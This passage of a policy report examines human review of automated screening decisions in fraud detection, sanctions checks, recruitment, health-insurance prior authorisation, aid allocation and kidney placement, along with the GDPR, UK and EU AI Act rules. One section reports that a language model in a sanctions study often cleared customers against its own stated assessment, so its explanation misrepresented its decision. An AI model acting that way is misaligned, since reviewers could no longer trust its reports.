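Reviewers make mistakes, which greatly narrows the range of probabilities in which review is worth its cost. The next table uses the costs from the payments example and varies the probability of fraud.

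| Reviewer | Release below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.1% | 95% |
| Misses 30%, wrongly blocks 5% | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| Misses 50%, wrongly blocks 5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |

Review is the cheapest choice when the probability of fraud is between the two limits. A perfect reviewer should see nearly every doubtful case. A reviewer who misses 30% of fraud should see only payments with a fraud probability of up to 5.6%, because above that the expected cost of missed fraud is too high.

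These limits are useful only if the detector's probabilities are accurate enough to put each case on the right side of the limit. With c at 0.2, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. But fraud detection may depend on narrower distinctions. If the detector gives a probability of 4% when the truth is 8%, the bank will review payments it should block. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) overstates the problem when it objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. It also objects that organisations usually don't know their error costs, and proposes instead limiting the share of cases the program may leave to a reviewer.

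*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the right answer is unclear for cases of that kind, from novelty rejection, where the program has seen few or no similar cases. A reviewer might do no better than the program on an ambiguous payment unless they can find out more, for example by calling the customer. A new kind of fraud may be easier for a person to recognise, but the program can be confidently wrong about it and never send it for review.

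### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns every rejection the same cost, as if all reviewers were equally good at all cases. A newer method, learning to defer, estimates whether the program or a particular person is more likely to be right about each case, and assigns the case accordingly. For example, a bank might find that one analyst is good at spotting stolen cards and another at spotting false identities.

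The bank can also pay for more information. In an example from *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), a bank chooses between two detectors and can buy the account's recent transactions or a report on the customer's device. It has to choose before it sees the information, and the purchase makes sense only if the expected gain in accuracy is worth more than the fee. In the payments example, cutting the reviewer's miss rate by one percentage point saves 4.30 per flagged payment. A report that costs 5 would have to cut the miss rate by at least 1.2 points to cover its cost, if it changed nothing else.

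The cost model also leaves out the limit on how many cases reviewers can take. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that sending every case to the most accurate person does not work if that person has no time left. When reviewers' time is limited, they should get the cases where review reduces cost the most, even if review would also have been the lowest-cost choice for many others.

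Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built a system that estimates each analyst's chance of error on each case, then assigns the cases to minimise the total cost of errors within everyone's workload. In simulated fraud detection with teams of nine analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with simpler methods. A program generated the analysts' decisions. According to *FiFAR* (2023), which provides data for such tests, large sets of real human predictions are expensive and hard to find. Simulated analysts don't get tired or begin to trust the system too much unless programmed to, so the saving with real analysts could be quite different.

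A shortage of experienced staff led HMRC to stop payments before checking payroll records. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked the records before suspending a claim, which removed 12% of the matches because the claimant still seemed to be working in the UK. HMRC could not get enough experienced staff for the full programme and used temporary workers instead. It considered the check too complicated for them, so it moved the check to the end of the process. The proportion of ineligible claims then fell from 54% in the pilot to 38%. The National Audit Office warns that other changes make the two stages hard to compare, and HMRC attributes the fall to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by phone.

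The people a system screens can also adapt, although the cost model treats *p* and *m* as fixed. Fraudsters may learn what the detector misses and what convinces a reviewer. Blocking makes such changes harder to detect, because a bank may discover that a purchase was fraudulent only if it lets the purchase through. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* calls this the problem of selective labels. A bank that blocks every suspicious payment will have little evidence of how many were good, so it could keep blocking a kind of payment long after fraudsters have abandoned it.

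### Selective abstention and selective friction

Once a case reaches a reviewer, the designer must still decide whether to show the reviewer the program's prediction. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to handle uncertain predictions. With selective abstention, the reviewer decides without seeing the prediction. With selective friction, the reviewer sees the prediction with a yellow flag that warns of the uncertainty. In both designs, the program shows its other predictions as usual.

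Their measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the program is certain and 1 when it gives a probability of 50%. A threshold of 0.72 would catch predictions between 20% and 80%, the same range as Chow's rule with c at 0.2. A payment with a 4.3% probability of fraud has an entropy of only 0.26, so it would reach the reviewer with no warning. An entropy threshold does not depend on the losses at stake, so it can miss cases where a small chance of a large loss calls for extra care.

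Abstention is meant to protect reviewers from bad advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this with 259 clinicians in the United States. Each read descriptions of nine hospital patients with severe breathing problems and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. The first three cases came without AI predictions. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians either to see all the AI's predictions or to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

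The next table covers only the conditions that the AI usually got wrong.

| Clinicians' situation | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI's predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions eliminated nearly all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have focused on the conditions for which the AI still showed a prediction. An earlier experiment, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), asked people to look for animals in wildlife photographs. According to Jabbour and colleagues, it found that deferral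 could reduce the harm from wrong AI advice, but its participants saw either the whole prediction or nothing.

The clinicians' results probably make abstention look better than it would in practice, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones. A real program would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong. However, missed treatments increased by only 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used such tools before, compared with 13 among the rest. This suggests that practice might help, though the comparison was exploratory and the two groups differed in other ways.

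If fraud reviewers' miss rate also rose from 31% to 42% when the program withheld its prediction, the expected cost of review would rise from about 153 to 200, and blocking, at 191, would become the less costly choice. But treating patients is very different from checking payments, so this is only a reason to test how reviewers respond to an abstention before relying on them.

Selective friction keeps the information that abstention discards, but no experiment here shows that it leads to better decisions. Sargeant and colleagues base their comparison on legal analysis and two hypothetical cases, a loan application and a prediction of reoffending. They favour friction on legal grounds but leave open how it affects decisions. They worry most that a lender, put off by the yellow flag, might refuse a loan that the program tentatively recommended. They cite research by Angelova and colleagues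 in which most human overrides of an algorithm were no better than random or favoured people who already had an advantage.

Both designs can affect groups unequally. A program's predictions tend to be less certain for groups it has less data on. With abstention, applications from these groups would more often go to an unaided loan officer, which could take longer and make the decision depend more on who was on duty. With friction, their applications would go through the same process as everyone else's but carry more warnings, which could hurt them depending on how lenders react.

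Abstention can also widen the accuracy gaps between groups among the cases a program decides with confidence. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained programs on five sets of photographs, X-rays and texts, then let them abstain when their confidence was low. Average accuracy rose in all five, but the least accurate group often gained little or nothing. On a language task, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the least accurate group and from 77% to 95% for the next least accurate. On a task of identifying hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the least accurate group fell as the program abstained more.

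The programs had learned misleading shortcuts. One that looked for fluid around the lungs in X-rays could use a chest tube as a clue, because doctors often treat the condition with one. It did worst on patients who had the fluid but no tube or other support device, who may be the ones nobody has diagnosed yet. A program that relies on such a shortcut can be confident and wrong, so abstaining on uncertain cases does not remove these errors. Jones and colleagues got better results when they first trained the programs to be about equally accurate for every group. Abstention then improved accuracy for all the groups, but this training requires knowing which group each training case belongs to.

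## How do current screening systems divide the work?

In banking, recruitment, health insurance and the allocation of scarce goods, software sorts the cases first, and people examine only some of them. If a payment may involve someone under sanctions, banks hold it until staff clear it. In recruitment and health insurance, a case that nobody examines properly tends to end in refusal. New designs for allocating humanitarian aid and donated kidneys reserve some decisions for people, but nobody has yet tested how well people would make them.

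### Sanctions and payment screening

Governments publish lists of people and organisations that banks may not serve. Banks search these lists for the names of their customers and of the parties to each payment. A possible match normally blocks the payment until a human reviewer checks it and decides whether to release it.

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) explains that staff usually work at two levels. A level-1 analyst compares the customer's name and date of birth with the entry on the sanctions list. If the evidence clearly shows that the customer is somebody else, the analyst clears, or "discounts", the alert. Otherwise the analyst escalates it to a level-2 investigator. Almost all alerts are false, because many people share names and one name can have several spellings. A wrong escalation wastes an investigator's time and prolongs the customer's wait, while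 a wrong discount lets a sanctioned person through.

Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, tested whether language models could do the level-1 work. The study is a preprint, but Huyut registered its hypotheses and tests before running the models. All three models were open-weight, so a bank could run them itself without sending customer data abroad.

Huyut created 1,200 fictional customers based on people on the British and EU lists, often with altered spellings or slightly different dates of birth, and 11,000 others who were not on the lists, including namesakes. A screening program raised the alerts, and each model judged them under a 291-word policy. For comparison, a simple rule discounted an alert if the dates of birth conflicted and escalated all other alerts.

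| Method | Listed people wrongly cleared | Innocent customers escalated, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 0% | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.9% | 16.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 2.2% | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.6% | 0.6 |

The models reduced the investigators' work because they could distinguish a different surname from a variant spelling. The rule could not, so it escalated every customer with a similar name and the same date of birth. Of 1,653 innocent customers with an alert, the rule escalated 298 and Gemma escalated 7.

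The first column leaves out 21 listed people because a bug had given them conflicting dates of birth. No listed person was supposed to have one, so the rule should have missed none of them. The rule followed the policy by clearing these 21 customers, but its decisions were counted as misses, which gave the models an advantage when they broke the policy. Before Huyut found the bug, the models had seemed about as safe as the rule. They had all passed the pre-registered test, which required them to miss no more than 2 percentage points more listed people than the rule, after allowing for chance.

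Without the 21 customers, the rule missed nobody and all three models failed the test. The upper confidence limits for their extra misses were between 2.5 and 3.2 points. Huyut made this correction after seeing the results, but the reason for it is convincing. The study had no human analysts, so it doesn't show whether the models are safer or less safe than the people they would replace.

The models made different kinds of mistakes. DeepSeek treated small date differences, such as a swapped day and month, as conflicts, despite a policy instruction not to. Gemma mostly mistook reordered or mistyped names for different names. In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen cleared the customer contrary to its own assessment of the name and date. A reviewer who read only Qwen's explanation would have found a correct analysis, but a simple program could catch the contradiction by comparing the assessment with the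 decision.

Huyut concludes that a human review sample should come from the alerts a model discounts, because investigators already see the escalated ones but would not see a wrong discount. A useful sample may have to be large. Gemma cleared about 1,660 customers with alerts, of whom 17 were on the lists, so a reviewer would have found about one for every 100 cleared customers. Listed people are much rarer among a real bank's customers, so a small random sample would probably contain none even if the model regularly missed them. Reviewers could improve their chances by concentrating on the weakest discounts, such as those Gemma based on the name alone.

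The screening program raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed people, more than any of the models missed. Of those 83, 62 had Arabic names in Turkish spelling, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. A second search method added to the program, which compares numerical representations of names, found only 10 of the 62. The size of this gap at a real bank would depend on its customers, because Huyut deliberately gave a sixth of the listed people such spellings.

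### Recruitment

Automated recruitment tools use material such as written applications and skills tests to score how well candidates fit a job. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, asked employers how they used these scores. Employers generally said they required managers to review the scores on a dashboard and choose candidates by hand. Most therefore believed that people were making the decisions.

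ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the regulator often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. In its case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as fully automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button to reject them.

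A low score on a job application shows a busy manager which applications to skip, whereas a sanctions alert is a request for someone to investigate. Nothing stops the manager from rejecting low-scoring applications unread, and an applicant whom the manager ignores does not get the job either.

Checking the successful candidates carefully would not reveal this problem. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 100 of them are suitable, and the tool puts 70 of the suitable ones among its 200 highest scores. A manager who reads those 200 applications closely can hire someone excellent, but 30 suitable people are rejected without anyone reading their applications. The employer has little reason to look for them, because it has more good candidates than it needs. If it read 100 of the other 800 applications at random, it would find about four suitable people and could estimate how many the tool was missing.

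The ICO describes a pattern but does not measure how many suitable people employers reject this way. It also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The survey came from Zinc, a company that sells background checks, so it is only a rough guide.

The ICO does not count people's help in designing the scoring as human involvement in a decision, because that work ends long before any particular candidate applies. It expects employers either to involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate or to apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions. Reviewing every application properly would remove much of the time saving that employers want from these tools, so reviewers are likely to go back to skimming when applications pile up.

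### Health insurance

American health insurers often require prior authorisation, where they decide whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. Large insurers say artificial intelligence never denies a request. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners calls this technically true. Software approves simple requests and sends the others to a clinician, so it cannot refuse a request itself.

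Sutter objects that the software still determines which requests are at risk of denial. A clinician who sees only requests that the software did not approve may expect to find something wrong with them. Sutter's company handles billing for hospitals and doctors, who lose money when insurers refuse to pay, so she is not neutral. But her concern fits the evidence that people's judgements move towards a recommendation they have already seen.

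A block on automated refusals can also become a formality. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described PXDX, a system the insurer Cigna used for claims submitted after treatment, when a wrong denial left the patient with a bill. An algorithm looked for tests and procedures that were not on a list of those approved for the patient's diagnosis. Many states require a doctor to review denials made on medical grounds, but Cigna's doctors signed these denials in batches.

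According to company documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Former employees said the doctors did not see patients' records. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further.

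The documents also show why the system was attractive. Processing an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. Batch denials removed most of that cost. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, officials expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. They acknowledged that patients might pay more. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial.

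One patient did appeal after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. Cigna paid only after an outside reviewer ruled in his favour, seven months after the test.

Reviewers with enough time may still lack the freedom to disagree. The news service STAT reported that UnitedHealth managers had told clinical staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. UnitedHealth says it uses the algorithm, nH Predict, only as a guide. Families of two patients who died are suing the company over the algorithm, but their allegations remain unproven. In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders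 UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

Medicare, the public programme that mainly covers older people, also began testing artificial intelligence for prior authorisation in six states in January 2026. The trial covers a few services that officials consider vulnerable to fraud or abuse. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that by June doctors and patients were complaining of errors, delays and red tape. These complaints are a warning, but they cannot show how often the system goes wrong.

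### Denials, appeals and errors

The largest body of figures on denials comes from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. These insurers made 52.8 million prior authorisation decisions in 2024 and denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises separate figures from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) on care after a hospital stay. These figures cover all denials, whether or not software played a part.

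The last column of the table multiplies the share of denials that people appealed by the share of those appeals that succeeded.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
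| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The success rate of about 81% in the first row covers only appealed denials, and patients and doctors may choose to appeal the ones they are most likely to win. For all services, nobody appealed 88.5% of the denials. If every successful appeal corrected an error, the error rate across all denials could be anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 98%, if they were all wrong. Appeal results alone cannot narrow that range.

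A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked a necessary document. An insurer may also grant an appeal to avoid the next stage, where an independent body hears the case and losing would harm the plan's public quality rating. A low success rate is just as hard to interpret, because it depends on how strictly an insurer reviews its own decisions. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA), some insurers overturned 14% of appealed denials for rehabilitation facilities and others as many as 86%.

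A random sample of denials gives a much better estimate of how many were wrong than appeals do. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) reports that experts reviewed a sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 large insurers made in one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules and should probably have been approved. An earlier study by the same office found that insurers overturned about 75% of appealed denials. The two studies cover different years, and the earlier one included payment denials, but the gap shows how misleading appeal figures can be.

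The sample also suggests that appeals leave many errors uncorrected. In 2018, insurers overturned 86,193 prior authorisation denials on appeal, less than 6% of the 1.5 million they had issued. If denials were wrong about as often in 2018 as in the 2019 sample, appeals corrected fewer than half of the wrong ones.

In many of these errors, insurers had either applied criteria that Medicare's rules do not contain, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan, or said that documents were missing when the patient's file already contained enough evidence. Neither kind of mistake was a matter of fine medical judgement. Insurers' clinical staff were supposed to review such requests, but this human step had not prevented the mistakes.

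The nursing facility figures are harder to explain away, because insurers overturned nearly every appealed denial. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) concludes that some patients had been refused care they needed. The contractor naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed nH Predict, handled half of all the requests, and insurers overturned 97% of its appealed denials. UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its own appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. When appeals almost always succeed, a denial mainly affects the people who do not appeal, and 82% of those denied a nursing facility did not. Across the three kinds of facility, the first denial delayed care by an average of five to six days for patients who later got what they had requested.

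### Aid that software may queue but not refuse

Humanitarian agencies rarely have enough money for everyone who qualifies, so any method of choosing leaves people out. Togo's Novissi programme used mobile phone data to find the poorest 29% of households. In a rural evaluation, it missed 53% of eligible households, according to the preprint *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026). A means test based on a household's visible characteristics would have missed about 37%, but it needed a national register that Togo did not have. Nowak also cites a review of 42 anti-poverty schemes in 25 countries, all of which missed at least 44%.

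AllotNet is Nowak's design for a program that would learn from people's choices about who should get aid first. It scores households, predicts how aid would affect them and builds a queue that fits the budget. A person then judges the cases and can ask why the program ranked a household where it did. Nowak allows the system to build a queue for review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own".

So far, Nowak has trained the program only on artificial data. He invented a population with known preferences and tested whether the program could recover them. It passed all 16 planned checks, although he acknowledges that two were weaker than their titles suggest. The tests show that the program can learn preferences of the kind he built into the data, but not that its rankings would be fair to real households or that a reviewer would notice an unfair one.

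The ban on rejection also protects people less than it seems to. Humanitarian appeals in 2025 received $12 billion of the $47.4 billion requested. If the money covers only the first quarter of a queue, a household near the end gets nothing, even though neither the program nor a person has refused it. A red-rated job applicant is in much the same position. The ban protects that household only if reviewers also look for people whom the program has ranked too low.

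### Auditing rules for donated kidneys

In the United States, the organisations that place donated kidneys offer each one to patients in order of priority. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that surgeons recover never reach a patient, often because they deteriorate while the organisation looks for someone to accept them. The organisation can place a kidney faster by departing from the order, but this passes over patients with a stronger claim.

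Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, an October preprint, propose a program that would recommend when to depart from the order. It estimates the probability, *p*, that someone will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. Keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order has a cost of 1, because the kidney may go to waste. Taking an easily placed one out of the order has a cost of 0.5, because it is unfair to the patients it bypasses. The expected costs are:

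normal order = 1 − p

out of order = 0.5p

Following the normal order and departing from it are equally good when *p* is 2/3. Following it is better above that value, and departing from it is better below. The program calculates a 99% confidence interval for *p* and abstains if the interval includes 2/3, because the better choice is then uncertain. It uses two models made of readable rules. If one model is certain and the other agrees or abstains, the program decides. If both abstain or they contradict each other, it defers the case to an expert.

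In a test on 21,574 past kidneys, the program decided 93.5% of the cases and deferred 6.5%. Pollack and colleagues suggest that clinicians could audit the 113 rules behind its decisions instead of checking every kidney, but clinicians have not yet done so. In the study, a language model compared the rules with medical research and recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for 8. Another program stood in for the experts who would decide the deferred cases.

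Auditing rules saves a lot of time, and correcting one rule improves every later decision that uses it. But if a reviewer approves a bad rule, the same mistake recurs wherever the rule is applied. A clinician who reads only the rule would also miss an unusual kidney that the rule does not suit.

The program may also defer the wrong cases. The substitute program was right on 70% of the deferred cases. When only one of its two models was certain, the program's predictions matched the historical outcome 57% or 61% of the time, depending on the model. Experts might therefore be more useful on those cases. Sending them these too would raise their share from 6.5% to about 21% of all kidneys.

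Another problem is that the program learns from past decisions to accept or refuse kidneys, which may have been mistaken. Six of the eight rules that the language model recommended reversing concerned donors with acute kidney injury. Recent studies suggest that kidneys from these donors can do well after a transplant, so the model recommended keeping them in the normal order. But if transplant centres kept refusing them, even medically good kidneys could be hard to place, and the change could waste more of them.

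### What happens if nobody reviews the case?

| System | What the software does alone | What needs a person | Result if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions screening | Passes names without a match | Releasing a held payment | The payment stays blocked |
| Recruitment | Scores and ranks applicants | In most employers' accounts, selecting candidates | The applicant does not get the job |
| Prior authorisation | Approves simple requests | Denying a request | The treatment remains unapproved |
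| AllotNet, as designed | Ranks households and builds the queue | Accepting or rejecting a household | The household gets no aid |
| Kidney program, as proposed | Recommends a route under audited rules | Deciding uncertain cases | Offers continue in the normal order while the kidney deteriorates |

Only sanctions screening blocks a release. Insurers say their software cannot deny a request, and AllotNet's rule forbids rejection, so both block refusals. The recruitment tools that the ICO describes block neither, because a manager can reject a low-scoring applicant without reading the application. The kidney program chooses between two routes, each of which can harm someone, so "release" and "refusal" do not really apply to it.

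In the first four systems, people don't get what they asked for if no reviewer responds. This default is deliberate in sanctions screening, where paying the wrong person breaks the law and a delay usually does less harm. In insurance and aid, it weakens the block on refusal, because waiting can harm people as much as being refused. The Shanghai hospital's software does the opposite, issuing a prescription if the online pharmacist does not answer in time.

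An insurer could adopt a similar default, approving any request that no clinician had answered by a deadline. It would then bear the cost of its own delays. Employers and aid agencies cannot do the same, because there are more applicants than jobs and more households than the budget can cover. They can find people whom the software has wrongly ranked low only by reading some of the low-ranked cases.

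## What does the law require of automated screening?

Most laws on automated screening restrict only significant decisions that software makes without a person, such as refusing a loan. They rely on a human reviewer to catch the software's errors, but few limit how many cases a reviewer may handle, set a minimum time for each case, or require reviewers to catch a certain share of the errors.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

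The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Its explanatory notes give as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

Article 22, which contains this right, has three exceptions. Software may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A law may, for example, authorise automated checks for fraud and tax evasion, but it must include suitable safeguards. Under the other two exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

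If no exception applies, a person must take part before the decision takes effect, so the rule works like an interlock. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the software can refuse an applicant first, and a person might review the case only if the applicant complains. Many applicants probably won't complain, just as most Medicare Advantage denials go unappealed.

### When a score counts as a decision

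An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having software produce a score and a person make the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited this option in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights because they were trade secrets. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

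The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this argument. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to provide that information, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a page by the law firm Bristows, the CJEU held that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it generates a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the first holding depended on the factual finding that a poor score from SCHUFA, the agency in the case, led to refusal "in almost all cases".

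Under that finding, a lender that refuses 99% of applicants with poor scores is probably covered, but it is unclear whether one that refuses 70% is. The refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of the score's influence, because a careful loan officer would often agree with an accurate score. A lender could measure that influence more directly by having staff decide a random sample of applications without seeing the score.

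### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Under the new test, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

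The Act also relaxed the restriction. Organisations may now generally let software make significant decisions alone if they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Most such decisions are therefore no longer blocked in advance, but people have a right to have them reviewed afterwards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

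The Act does not set a number of minutes or cases that would make human involvement meaningful, but ministers can specify by regulation what counts. The data protection regulator considers clicking a button insufficient, as when a recruitment manager rejects low-scoring candidates after a glance.

Under both the British test and Article 22, a decision is no longer solely automated once a person is meaningfully involved, so the special rights to human intervention and to contest the decision no longer apply. This gives organisations an incentive to avoid these duties by adding a reviewer who does just enough to count as meaningfully involved. Sargeant and colleagues warn that if human involvement fails to protect people, the legal frameworks that depend on it may be inadequate.

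### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed requirements for the reviewer. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, public benefits and credit scoring. The Act's credit-scoring category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the fraud detector in the earlier payments example would probably not be high-risk.

Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity among those requirements.

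The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to enable the overseer to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
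- intervene, or stop the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The second item requires only that overseers be aware of the bias, which is easier than resisting it. The provider must enable this awareness, but the organisation using the system, called the deployer, controls the caseload and targets that may make the bias worse. A separate article does require the deployer to choose and support overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority.

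The fourth item corresponds roughly to an override, which affects one case, and the fifth to a shutdown, which affects every case. Article 14 does not define a safe state for a program that processes benefit claims, where a halt could leave every claimant without money.

**Two-person confirmation.** Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a camera. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is a fail-closed interlock, because an unconfirmed match has no effect.

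Suppose each reviewer accepts 30% of false matches and rejects 10% of true ones. If their errors are independent, both will accept 9% of the false matches, but at least one will reject 19% of the true ones. The rule thus protects people from false identification but loses more true matches. The protection would be weaker if the same resemblance misled both reviewers.

EU or national law can also exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person check if the check is considered disproportionate. The rule may therefore not apply where an error would do the most harm, since a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refused entry.

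### The postponed dates

Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The new dates are:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety law in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

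The first group had been due to comply from 2 August 2026. According to the regulation, the deadline was delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. A system put on the market before the relevant date must meet the requirements only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so the provider can keep selling copies of an unchanged system. An employer could buy a recruitment tool in 2029 that never had to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

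The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now help their staff develop "AI literacy", but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. Deployers still have a separate duty to choose competent overseers for high-risk systems.

### Banks and health insurers

Rules for particular industries can be more specific about which decisions need a person. Huyut cites a new EU anti-money-laundering regulation that applies from July 2027. It lets banks use AI in due diligence, the checks on who their customers are and what risks they pose. But decisions to begin, refuse or maintain a business relationship, or to increase or reduce the checks, must be "subject to meaningful human intervention". Customers can also obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it.

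This rule covers both acceptance and refusal, so it should expose reviewers to wrongful acceptances as well as wrongful refusals. It is less clear how the rule would apply to the language models that Huyut tested. When a model clears a sanctions alert, the bank normally keeps the customer, even though the model has not formally made that decision. If banks treat the clearance as a minor step outside the rule, nobody may review the cases in which a listed person gets through.

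California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

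Batch denials like those reported at Cigna would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. The law is also unusual in prohibiting delay as well as denial. But software has to send requests it doesn't approve to a clinician, where they may wait for days. It is debatable whether the software or the insurer's staffing has then delayed the care.

SB 1120 does not stop an insurer from showing the clinician the software's recommendation to deny. The clinician may follow every step the law requires and still give that recommendation too much weight.

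### The Data Protection Supervisor's twelve assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, examined these weaknesses in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The paper lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight, several of which are directly relevant to the laws above, but it offers no legal interpretation.

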